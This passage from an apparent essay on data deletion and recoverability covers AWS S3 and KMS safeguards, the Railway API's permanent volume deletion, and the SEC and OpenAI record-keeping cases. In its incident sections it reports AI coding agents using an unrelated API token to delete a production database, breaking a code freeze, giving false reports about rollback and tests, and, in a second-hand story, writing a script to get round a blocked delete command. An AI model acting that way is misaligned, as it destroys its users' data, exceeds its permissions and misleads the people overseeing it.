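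*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (AWS, 2026) announced another kind of hold on 8 September 2026. An event hold is for records whose retention period starts with a future event, such as the end of a contract. The version stays locked while the hold is on, and releasing the hold starts a retention period of fixed length. With a one-year period, releasing the hold on 1 January 2027 keeps the version locked until 1 January 2028. AWS also suggests event holds as a recovery window against ransomware or accidental deletion. If an agent releases an event hold by mistake, the owner has until the end of the retention period to notice. Removing a legal hold by mistake unlocks the version immediately, unless a retention period is also running.

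All these locks apply to versions, so a plain delete can still succeed on a locked object. The delete adds a marker and leaves the locked version untouched. Delete markers can't be locked. Object Lock therefore protects an object's content but not uninterrupted access to it. An agent might put markers on ten years of locked records, and the records would appear to be missing until somebody removed the markers.

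A lock on one version doesn't cover later versions. If a company locks the January version of its accounts and saves a new version in February, the February version is unlocked unless someone locks it or the bucket applies a lock by default. The newest version, which the owner probably cares about most, may then be the only one an agent can destroy.

Locks can also make a mistake irreversible by preventing deletion. The maximum retention period is 100 years. If an agent uploads a huge set of faulty files and locks them in compliance mode for that long, the company must pay to store them or give up its account. A rule against losing data doesn't cover this, because no content is lost. An administrator can guard against it by setting a shorter maximum in the bucket's policy.

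### Losing an object without deleting it

Overwriting can destroy an object without a delete request. According to AWS, uploading or copying an object to a key already in use in an unversioned bucket overwrites the existing object. In a bucket with versioning suspended, the same happens to an existing null version. An agent that saves this month's figures as `accounts.csv` may therefore destroy last month's. The `If-None-Match` header can prevent this by making the upload fail if the key is already in use.

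S3 carries out lifecycle rules automatically as objects age, and owners use them to limit storage costs. The `Expiration` action applies to current versions. It adds a delete marker in a versioned bucket but destroys the object in an unversioned one. The `NoncurrentVersionExpiration` action applies to versions that a newer version or a delete marker has replaced. AWS's page *NoncurrentVersionExpiration* states that S3 permanently deletes these versions when they expire.

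This second action sets the recovery window. If a rule destroys old versions after 30 days, the company has 30 days to notice a soft delete or a bad overwrite. AWS says the common range is 7 to 90 days. Without such a rule, S3 keeps old versions until somebody deletes them, so versioning has no built-in recovery window like Gmail's 30 days.

An agent can cause old versions to be permanently deleted without sending a delete request. Suppose a company keeps old versions for 90 days and asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. Old versions cost as much to store as current ones, so the agent changes the lifecycle rule to 7 days. Versions replaced more than a week ago are now due for permanent deletion, including the content of anything soft-deleted by mistake last month. The agent may honestly report that it deleted nothing.

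Such losses can be hard to trace. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains that CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, doesn't record lifecycle actions on objects. Another kind of log does record them and distinguishes permanent deletions from new delete markers, but the owner has to turn it on, and AWS doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

S3 doesn't support lifecycle rules in buckets with MFA delete, and a lifecycle rule can't permanently delete a locked version before its lock ends. For data with neither protection, AWS advises owners to turn off expiry rules before they begin a recovery, so that versions don't expire during it.

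S3 encrypts all new objects, and some customers use keys that they manage themselves in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). If a customer destroys such a key, the objects encrypted under it remain in storage but become unreadable. Object Lock doesn't prevent this, even in compliance mode, because it protects the stored data and not the key.

Customers can only schedule a KMS key for deletion, and AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. Anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion until the period ends. After that, the key and the data encrypted with it are unrecoverable. Scheduling a key's deletion is therefore a soft delete of everything that depends on the key.

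During the wait nobody can encrypt or decrypt with the key, so a busy application may soon fail and alert its owner. If the key protects an archive that nobody opens for a month, the owner gets no such warning. AWS suggests setting an alarm for attempts to use the key, but it also goes off only if somebody tries. The owner can't look up how much data would become unreadable either, since KMS doesn't count what customers have encrypted with a key. It is safer to disable the key, which the owner can reverse at any time.

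AWS recommends that owners who want to stop users from removing objects deny them both delete permissions and permission to change lifecycle rules, which can delete objects automatically. This resembles a ban on delete commands, extended to cover one indirect route. It blocks harmless soft deletes, and in an unversioned bucket it still lets an agent destroy an object by overwriting it.

*Undoing Changes in S3 Files* recommends denying an agent permission to delete versions, change the versioning state or change lifecycle rules. The agent can still hide objects, but it can't delete a version or shorten the time the owner has to restore it. Overwritten data is also recoverable, since S3 Files requires versioning. With these limits, AWS's servers come close to enforcing a rule against unrecoverable loss, but the limits don't cover encryption keys. An owner who manages her own keys has to restrict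 separately who may schedule their deletion.

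## Backups: the PocketOS database deleted on Railway

Railway is a platform where companies host their programs and databases. It keeps a database's files on a virtual disk called a "volume". Until April 2026, the effect of deleting a volume depended on how the request was made. A customer who deleted one in the dashboard, Railway's management website, had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted one through Railway's API destroyed it immediately.

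An AI agent used Railway's API to delete the volume that held the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Car-rental businesses use its software for reservations, payments and customer records.

### The deletion and the weekend after it

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He described what happened in a post on X, which Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live "production" system. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume.

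To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he said Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

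When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only", and quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive git commands. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if this one is right, the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting, though perhaps not about whether the deletion was permanent. Permanently deleting a staging volume might have done PocketOS little harm, since test data is usually easy to recreate.

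The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026, which matches Crane's account. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* also places it on a Friday and calls 23 April the day before. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would mean Saturday, but was apparently counting from Crane's post.

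Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. He had restored a three-month-old backup by then, and he wrote that customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes how he and his customers rebuilt bookings made after that backup by hand from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* wrongly gives the 30 hours as the length of the outage.

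On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper told ABC News that his team had restored it 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch. PocketOS had been without its recent bookings for roughly two days after the deletion.

### Two ways to delete the same volume

Railway had built its 48-hour window to prevent this kind of accident. Abdelwahab explains how it works in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a post from before the incident. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway checks that the person has access to that environment, is an admin, and can complete two-factor authentication if the account uses it. Railway then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the admins. If anyone cancels before then, Railway restores the volume; otherwise it destroys it.

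The delay depends on a value called `delayDeletion` that one part of Railway's software passes to another. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, a deletion without that value goes straight to the final step.

Less than two weeks before PocketOS lost its database, a Railway employee told another customer, antjanlaban (2026, *Postgres volume lost*), that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window in Railway's documentation on volumes covered only deletions in the dashboard. The customer's database wouldn't start because two volumes were mounted in the same place. On 13 April the customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them, but chose the one that held the production data. The customer had asked for any snapshot, even a low-level one from Railway's own infrastructure. Nobody offered one, and Railway's software later marked the thread as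 solved.

So an agent checking whether it could undo a volume deletion might have found either of two answers. The page on volumes described a 48-hour recovery window, but the API documentation, which the employee quoted, included the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." An agent that read only the page on volumes would have had good reason to think `volumeDelete` was a soft delete.

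Unlike Gmail's permissions, Crane's token didn't distinguish between trashing something and deleting it permanently. He complained that Railway's tokens had blanket permissions. Railway disputed this four days after the deletion in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made the right choice obvious.

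A token limited to staging would have stopped this agent. But the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens only restrict where a token works, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. So a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete a production volume.

### What happened to the backups

Crane wrote that the single call had deleted the database and "all volume-level backups". Railway stored those backups in the same volume as the data, and Crane quoted its documentation, which says that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The OECD's summary omits "volume-level" and says that "all backups" were deleted, which can't be right, because Crane restored the three-month-old one.

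Railway's account is different. Abdelwahab wrote in the post that the API call performed a "cascading delete", "making the backups look unavailable in the UI". A cascading delete removes a record and the records that depend on it. Abdelwahab added that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case hardware fails or a data center is lost, whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

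According to Crane, the recent backups no longer existed, but according to Railway, they were only hidden from view. Crane couldn't have told the difference, since either way he had no recent backup he could restore. Railway hasn't made clear which copy it used to recover the data. Cooper mentioned both user backups and disaster backups in a statement to ABC News, but didn't attribute the recovery to either.

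Railway's documentation supports Crane's view of what a customer should expect. Railway's *Backups* lists the deletion of all backups among the feature's known limitations, and Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume. The design makes that plausible. The backups are incremental, so each stores only what has changed and shares the rest with the volume or other backups. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, a deletion ends with a recursive destroy in ZFS, the file system on Railway's machines. That command removes a volume's snapshots along with the volume. It is unclear whether the agent's call got as far as destroying PocketOS's snapshots.

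It is also unclear how recent the recovered data was. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". Neither said how old the restored copy was. A backup made on Friday morning wouldn't contain a booking made at noon that day, so a complete recovery would have required a very recent copy or another source for the last entries.

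### Backups that go with the data

A backup makes an action recoverable only if the backup survives the action. Suppose an agent runs a faulty command that erases every booking for June. If Railway backed up the volume the night before, the owner can restore that backup and lose only the changes made since. But if the agent deletes the whole volume and its backups are deleted with it, the owner can't restore that backup. A backup existed before the agent acted in both cases, so checking that one exists isn't enough. The agent also needs to check whether the backup would survive the call it is about to make.

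Railway describes two further kinds of protection for Postgres, a common database program. Point-in-time recovery continuously saves a record of changes to a separate storage bucket, so the owner can restore the database to the minute before a mistake, going back about four weeks. A logical dump is a copy the owner exports with the `pg_dump` command and can restore anywhere. According to Railway's guide, only off-site dumps survive the deletion of a project or volume.

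The guide suggests uploading an off-site dump either to a store outside Railway or to a Railway bucket, and its instructions begin by creating the bucket in the same project. A `volumeDelete` call wouldn't delete that bucket, but an agent with a token for the whole account might be able to delete it with a second request. A dump stored with another provider, under a login that the agent can't find, would survive both requests.

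Railway also recommends practicing a restore and recording how long it took and how old the dump was. An owner can use these figures to estimate how long a real recovery would take and how much data would stay lost.

Restoring a backup may remove newer ones. The Postgres guide warns that it does, but the *Backups* page states that they stay on the previous volume, which remains in the project. If the guide is right, an agent that restores Monday's backup to repair a small error loses Tuesday's and Wednesday's. If the *Backups* page is right, those backups are lost only if someone later deletes the old volume, which will look unused by then.

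### A copy that only the provider can reach

Railway could recover the PocketOS data all along. Crane couldn't restore it himself, and for more than 30 hours he couldn't even find out whether anyone could. The agent had no access to the disaster backups either, and nothing suggests that it knew of them when it sent the request. Crane had no way to get the data back by Saturday morning, though Railway could restore it by Sunday, so whether the loss was unrecoverable depends on who was trying to restore the data and how soon it was needed.

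Railway's staff didn't always tell customers about such copies. In March 2026, grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing (dab15672-ba39-4628-9ee4-9b3258156be3)*, asked whether Railway had a snapshot of some lost files. An employee mentioned the 48-hour window and added that otherwise "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". The employee may have meant only backups that customers can request. But if Railway was already keeping disaster backups of every volume, it may have had copies of this customer's data and antjanlaban's that it didn't offer them.

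Crane got further, after a post that had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday. An owner writing a rule for an agent can't count on that kind of attention. If the rule allows any deletion that somebody might be able to reverse, it allows deletions that would be permanent in practice for most customers.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, also got his data back from a copy he couldn't see. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to manage his AWS account through Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a "state file". Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved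 as if nothing existed yet and began to create duplicates of his live systems.

Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the old one. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup more simply with `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file, and Grigorev let it run. The command would have removed duplicates before the state file was replaced, but now it removed the live course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, and the database's automatic snapshots.

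Grigorev could see in the AWS console that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS then found a snapshot that his console didn't show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. Like Crane, he had been relying on backups that were deleted with the database.

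Afterwards he set up copies that don't depend on the database or on Terraform, and a nightly test that restores a backup and checks that the result works. He also turned on deletion protection, though he acknowledges that someone can turn it off from the command line. He is doubtful about blocking particular commands. In the interview he recalled a post about someone who had blocked `rm -rf` for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex then wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. The story is second-hand, but an agent that did this would have complied with the ban and still caused the loss that the ban was meant to prevent.

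### The Saturday without reservations

Crane's customers needed their data before Sunday because, he wrote, people were arriving at rental offices on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings. Rental companies that had joined PocketOS within the past three months had no accounts in the old backup, but Stripe, the payment service, was still billing them. He expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

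Railway's recovery presumably spared him much of that work, but it came too late for Saturday's rentals. By Sunday, a complete list of Saturday's reservations could help with accounts and apologies, but any renters who had given up had already gone elsewhere. PocketOS probably also had to merge the recovered database, which stopped on Friday, with another containing whatever its customers had entered or rebuilt since.

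A rule against unrecoverable loss covers this harm only if it sets a short enough deadline for recovery. Suppose Crane had told the agent never to cause a loss that Railway couldn't reverse within a week. The deletion wouldn't have broken that rule. If he had instead prohibited any loss that PocketOS couldn't reverse itself within an hour, the deletion would have broken the rule, whether or not Railway had disaster backups.

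### A recovery window for the API

Railway changed `volumeDelete` within days. Abdelwahab announced that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours" and that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. sungkhum asked about the problem in a Railway support forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway confirmed that the API call had the same two-day grace period as the dashboard.

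If the window had existed on 24 April, the same request from the agent would have led to an email with a restoration link to PocketOS's admins that afternoon, and the outage might have lasted only until one of them opened it. A rule that forbids `volumeDelete` applies equally before and after the change, although the call destroyed a volume in April and only scheduled the destruction in May. An agent that judges the call by its effect needs current information, and documentation can be out of date. In August 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described the deletion as permanent. An agent that relied on it would be too cautious, which is a less harmful mistake than the one an agent could have made in April by relying on the page on volumes.

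*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, July 2026) describes an attempt to rescue a deleted volume by attaching it to another service from the command line. Railway's support bot replied that a soft-deleted volume is frozen and must be restored through the link emailed to the workspace's admins. An agent that realizes its mistake therefore can't simply reattach the volume, and has to tell someone who receives the email. The agent also can't easily make matters worse, because nobody, not even Railway's staff, can shorten the 48-hour window, according to the bot's reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026). Gmail's trash has no such protection, since anyone using the mailbox can empty it at once.

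Forty-eight hours is still a short time for a company that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, Railway destroys it at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and an admin who reads the email on Monday is too late to restore it.

The API's response to a deletion doesn't include the restore window. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API kept returning `true` while the volume stayed on the list. The user took this for a failure and retried several times before the bot replied that the volume was already waiting for deletion. The volume had no service attached, so it didn't appear in the dashboard either, and the email was the only sign that it could still be restored. An agent that misread the response in the same way might look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

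One such method is wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. On 7 May, after Railway's change, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after replacing a volume that held a production database. The user was told that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if they had wiped it instead. An agent told "never delete a volume" could not use the operation that Railway can now reverse, but could still wipe the volume without breaking the letter of the rule.

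## A deletion that was undone: Replit and the SaaStr database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes without his permission. He got the data back within about a day, using a feature that the agent had told him wouldn't work. Neither Lemkin nor the company behind the agent treated the complaint as settled by the recovery, which suggests that rules like his aren't only about unrecoverable loss.

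The company, Replit, runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an agent, a practice called "vibe coding". Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people running software businesses. He had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app around a database of business contacts. Lemkin and Replit both used the word "production", which The Stack (2025) thought rather grand for such a young project.

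### The freeze and the command

Lemkin had declared a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capitals.

The agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push`, apparently on the evening of 17 July. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that this had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The command runs a script that the project defines, and a script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the app's code. The command doesn't contain the word "delete", so a filter for delete commands would probably have let it through.

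When asked why it had deleted the database, the agent replied that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Like the PocketOS agent's explanation, this is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the queries did come back empty, the agent may have mistaken the database for an empty one. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been working with it for only nine days.

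### What the rollback restored and discarded

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data. LatestLY's copy of his post about this is dated 18 July, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) puts it on 19 July, perhaps because of time zones.

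A Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery, but Lemkin said he did it himself, and Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* gives the same account. Because an ordinary user could recover the data with an ordinary button, the agent had in effect carried out a soft delete.

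Replit (2025) had announced the feature as "time travel" two months earlier, on 16 May. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how it worked. Replit's agent saved a checkpoint at each milestone, such as a finished feature. Replit kept the app's data with Neon, a database company that also stores a history of changes, typically for up to seven days. When a user asked to preview a checkpoint, Neon created a "branch", a version of the database as it stood at that checkpoint, and Replit ran the old code against it. The preview did not change the live database. If the user then chose to roll back, Replit replaced the current database with the branch and restored the code from the same checkpoint.

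Going back to a checkpoint also discards everything that came after it. Replit's guide at the time, which The Stack quotes, said this included edits by the user or the agent, database changes and the conversation with the agent. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint at three o'clock, the owner adds forty contacts at four, and the agent deletes the database at six. Rolling back restores the contacts that existed at three, but not the forty added later. Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages on the day of the deletion. That work could have survived the rollback only if the agent had saved a checkpoint after finishing it. The published accounts don't identify the checkpoint he used or mention anything lost.

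According to Soto, losing the conversation also returns the agent's memory to its state at the checkpoint. If the owner declared a freeze after that point, the agent no longer has the instruction, and the owner must repeat it. The agent's admission of what it did is lost from its memory too, so an owner who wants evidence should save the admission before rolling back, as Lemkin did with screenshots.

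An agent that restored an old checkpoint to remove a bug could therefore also destroy good records, as could AWS's sample rollback code.

### What remained wrong

Lemkin and Replit both still objected to the deletion after they knew the data was recoverable. Their posts from that point are better evidence about recoverable deletions than Lemkin's angriest posts, which he may have written while he believed the data was gone. The Register quotes a post from 19 July in which Lemkin acknowledged that the rollback had worked and added, "But you can't overwrite a production database." The next day Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and wrote in the same post, "Thankfully, we have backups." NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

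Masad's list of fixes is better evidence of what Replit believes than the company's public apology to an unhappy customer, because much of the list had nothing to do with recovering data. Replit would give each app separate databases for development and live use, so that an agent working on the code couldn't reach live data. It would also build a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Both fixes restrict what the agent can do without the owner's agreement.

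Restoring the records didn't change the fact that the agent had disobeyed Lemkin by making a decision he had reserved for himself. On 20 July he asked for another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. Nobody reported any lost data that time, but he still complained, and concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. SaaStr later gave Replit credit for the planning mode but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

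The interruption was minor compared with the PocketOS outage, which left car-rental offices without their reservations. Lemkin lost some hours and was quite upset, but he was working in Replit again on the 19th.

The agent made other false statements besides the one about rollback. On 17 July, in a post quoted by TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and misreporting a test. It had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, which The Register treats as a separate error from the deletion. After a rollback, the owner still has to work out which of the agent's other reports were false. Invented records can also make a recovery harder to check, because a table of fictional customers may have the right number of rows.

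Lemkin wrote on 18 July that he would never trust Replit again, but within months he had clearly gone back to relying on it. In SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025), he described Replit's agent as part of his team and said he had built more than ten apps by vibe coding. He had just given a talk at Replit, which may have made his account a little warmer.

### How much the freeze explains

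A good objection to drawing any lesson about deleting from this case is that Lemkin forbade all changes. Moving a button or correcting a spelling mistake would also have broken the freeze. On this view, the case shows that a person who forbids every change will object when an agent makes one, but we can learn little from it about a person who writes only "do not delete anything".

The objection is largely right, but the prospect of unrecoverable loss did make this breach of the code freeze more serious. In the post announcing the deletion, Lemkin recalled getting up early the day before, excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He had put up with those earlier breaches, but this one made him swear off the product. The obvious difference is that it destroyed live records, which for a while he believed were gone for good.

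Someone who thinks that bans on deleting are only about irreversibility could also say that Lemkin and Masad were objecting to a risk. The agent had no good reason to think the data could be restored, and afterwards it insisted that recovery was impossible. Running the command was therefore reckless even though the records came back, much as driving through a red light is reckless even if the crossing is empty. A rule against unrecoverable loss can forbid risking the loss as well as causing it. This explains Masad's "should never be possible" quite well, because the next customer might have no usable checkpoint.

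Lemkin's ban was about more than irreversible loss. That concern doesn't explain the complaint of 20 July, when no data seems to have been at stake, or the wording of the freeze, which required the owner's permission. An agent that knew it could restore every record from Replit's checkpoints would still have broken his instruction by running the command. This case doesn't show whether a bare "do not delete" also reserves the decision to the owner, so an owner who wants that protection would do well to write "without my permission", as Lemkin did.

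### When the agent is wrong about recovery

Masad wrote that the agent had made its mistaken report because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and that Replit would now make it search them. But the public quick-start guide already said that a rollback included database changes. The Stack suggested that Lemkin had been too ready to take the agent's word. Lemkin came to a similar view, telling Fortune that another time he would have challenged the report and found that it was wrong. Even after the correction, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the deletion as having happened "without warning or rollback".

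If an agent wrongly believes before acting that a deletion would be permanent, it will probably leave the data alone or ask, which causes a short delay. After a deletion, the same mistake can make a recoverable loss permanent. SaaStr wrote that the agent's claim "nearly prevented data recovery". With about seven days of history, an owner who believed such a claim and spent two weeks rebuilding her records by hand could have let the only good copy expire.

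The opposite mistake is worse under a loss rule, because an agent that wrongly thinks it can restore a database may delete it and believe that it has kept to the rule. An agent could easily make this mistake with Replit's current design. In July 2025, testing and live use shared one database, which is how the agent came to delete live data and why rolling back the project restored it. Replit has since separated the two, and according to its *Data recovery*, checkpoint rollback "never touches your production database". An agent that relied on accounts of the 2025 incident would wrongly conclude that a checkpoint protects the live data.

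By default, the owner can restore the live database to any second in the past seven days, but she can shorten that window to six hours or turn it off. Paid plans also offer daily backups if she switches them on. If she has turned off the restore window and never switched on backups, she may have no way to restore the live data herself. Replit's *Production databases* warns that an app may instead use an outside database whose connection details the owner added, and Replit's tools presumably can't restore that one.

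Giving the agent the documentation helps only if the documentation is clear. *Data recovery* describes a rollback that restores the development database along with the files. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects the extra option to restore it. An agent that had read only *Data recovery* might roll back after a bad deletion and report that the data was restored when only the code was.

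Trying a restore to see whether it works is risky. Restoring the live database to an earlier moment replaces the current data, and Replit warns that the owner can then restore to an even earlier moment but not a later one. If an agent picks Monday when the deletion happened on Thursday, it loses three days of good records. Restoring a daily backup is safer because Replit keeps the replaced data, but the owner needs Replit's support staff to recover that data.

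Previews that include the data, as they did in Soto's account, avoid this problem because the user can check the old version for the missing records before replacing anything. In SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, Lemkin advises people to practice rolling back on the first day, while little is at stake, and to learn what a rollback preserves and loses.

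## Laws on destroying records: US broker-dealers, the order to OpenAI and the right to erasure

An instruction like Lemkin's freeze doesn't specify who must be able to restore the data, how soon or for how long. Laws about records usually specify at least some of these things. Securities firms in the United States must keep records so that regulators can see the originals years later. In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. European data protection law, by contrast, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data.

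### From unerasable disks to an audit trail

Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep records such as ledgers, customers' orders and business correspondence, most for three or six years. Paragraph (f) governs electronic storage.

The SEC wrote that paragraph with optical disks in mind. In its 1997 release, the SEC described a technology that records data in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", the "write once, read many" (WORM) model that Amazon's Object Lock also uses. Until 2022, a firm that kept its records electronically had to use that format. If a stored record contained an error, the firm had to leave it in place and add a corrected one.

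The WORM (write once, read many) requirement in effect banned erasing and overwriting records, however many other copies the firm had, and the storage itself enforced the ban. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) reports that broker-dealers had long seen little benefit in WORM records. This is probably partly because a firm's everyday software changes records constantly, so the WORM copies sit in a separate archive that staff seldom open.

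In October 2022 the SEC kept WORM as an option and added an alternative. According to the SEC, the change took effect on 3 January 2023, with a compliance date of 3 May. A firm may now use a system that allows changes and deletions, provided that the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. FINRA (2022), the body through which the industry regulates itself, lists what the trail must include:

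- every modification or deletion of a record or any part of it;
- the date and time of each action;
- where applicable, the identity of the person who took it;
- any other information that the firm needs to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

The SEC describes the required result as "the recreation of an original record if it is altered, over-written, or erased".

Suppose a clerk records a customer's order at $41.20 a share, and an agent later changes the price to $41.02. In WORM storage, the first record stays as it was, and the agent can only add a second. Under the audit-trail option, the agent may overwrite the price, but the firm must be able to produce the $41.20 version and show who changed it and when. The firm must also be able to re-create the order if the agent deletes it.

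The SEC wanted to give firms more flexibility and bring the rule closer to the way they already kept records, while protecting the authenticity and reliability of the originals. Davis Polk writes that the SEC also tried to make the rules less dependent on any one technology. A requirement to be able to re-create the original can apply to storage systems designed after 1997.

The audit-trail option is close to a rule against unrecoverable loss. It treats altering, overwriting and erasing a record alike, and compliance depends on whether the firm can recover the original. It also specifies some details that "do not delete anything" leaves open. The firm must be able to re-create the record throughout the retention period and give it to regulators in what the SEC calls a "reasonably usable electronic format". Once the period ends, Rule 17a-4 no longer prevents the firm from destroying the record.

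The firm must also be able to show who deleted a record and when. If it has no audit trail and restores a deleted order from last night's backup, it recovers the exact text but still hasn't met the requirement. This part of the rule could also cause trouble for a firm whose agent works under an employee's login, because the trail may name the employee for changes that the agent made.

Davis Polk explains that the rule also requires a broker-dealer to keep a backup that meets the same technical standard, or to have redundancy at least as good as a backup system would provide. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) adds that under both options the system must automatically check that it is storing and retaining records completely and accurately. The rule still allows some data to be lost. WilmerHale notes that one of the requirements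 doesn't cover each version of the information that a broker-dealer updates during the day as securities change hands.

An agent could put the firm in breach without deleting or editing any records. If it turned off the audit trail to save storage, the next routine correction would destroy an original record. If the trail were running, the agent could delete an order and the firm would still comply, because it could re-create the order from the trail. A ban on delete commands would prevent that deletion but still let the agent turn off the trail.

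### Chats that users deleted and OpenAI kept

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They claim, among other things, that people use ChatGPT to get copies of their articles without paying. ChatGPT's answers to users are therefore evidence, and OpenAI was regularly deleting some of them.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It also removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

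In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute, refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted or make them anonymous. By May she had no clear answer. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

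Under the order, users could still remove chats from their accounts, but OpenAI moved the content to a separate secure system instead of destroying it. Only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could access that system, and only to meet legal obligations. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

A chat deleted in June 2025 therefore looked gone to the user, but OpenAI could still produce it. If an agent had deleted a sensitive chat that month and promised its owner that OpenAI would destroy it within 30 days, it would have been wrong, though the same promise would have been right in March. The court needed OpenAI to be able to recover the content, whether or not the user could.

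When Wang refused on 16 May to reconsider the order, she explained her concern with a hypothetical user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete all their searches. If many people had done that, infringement would look rarer in the surviving chats than it was.

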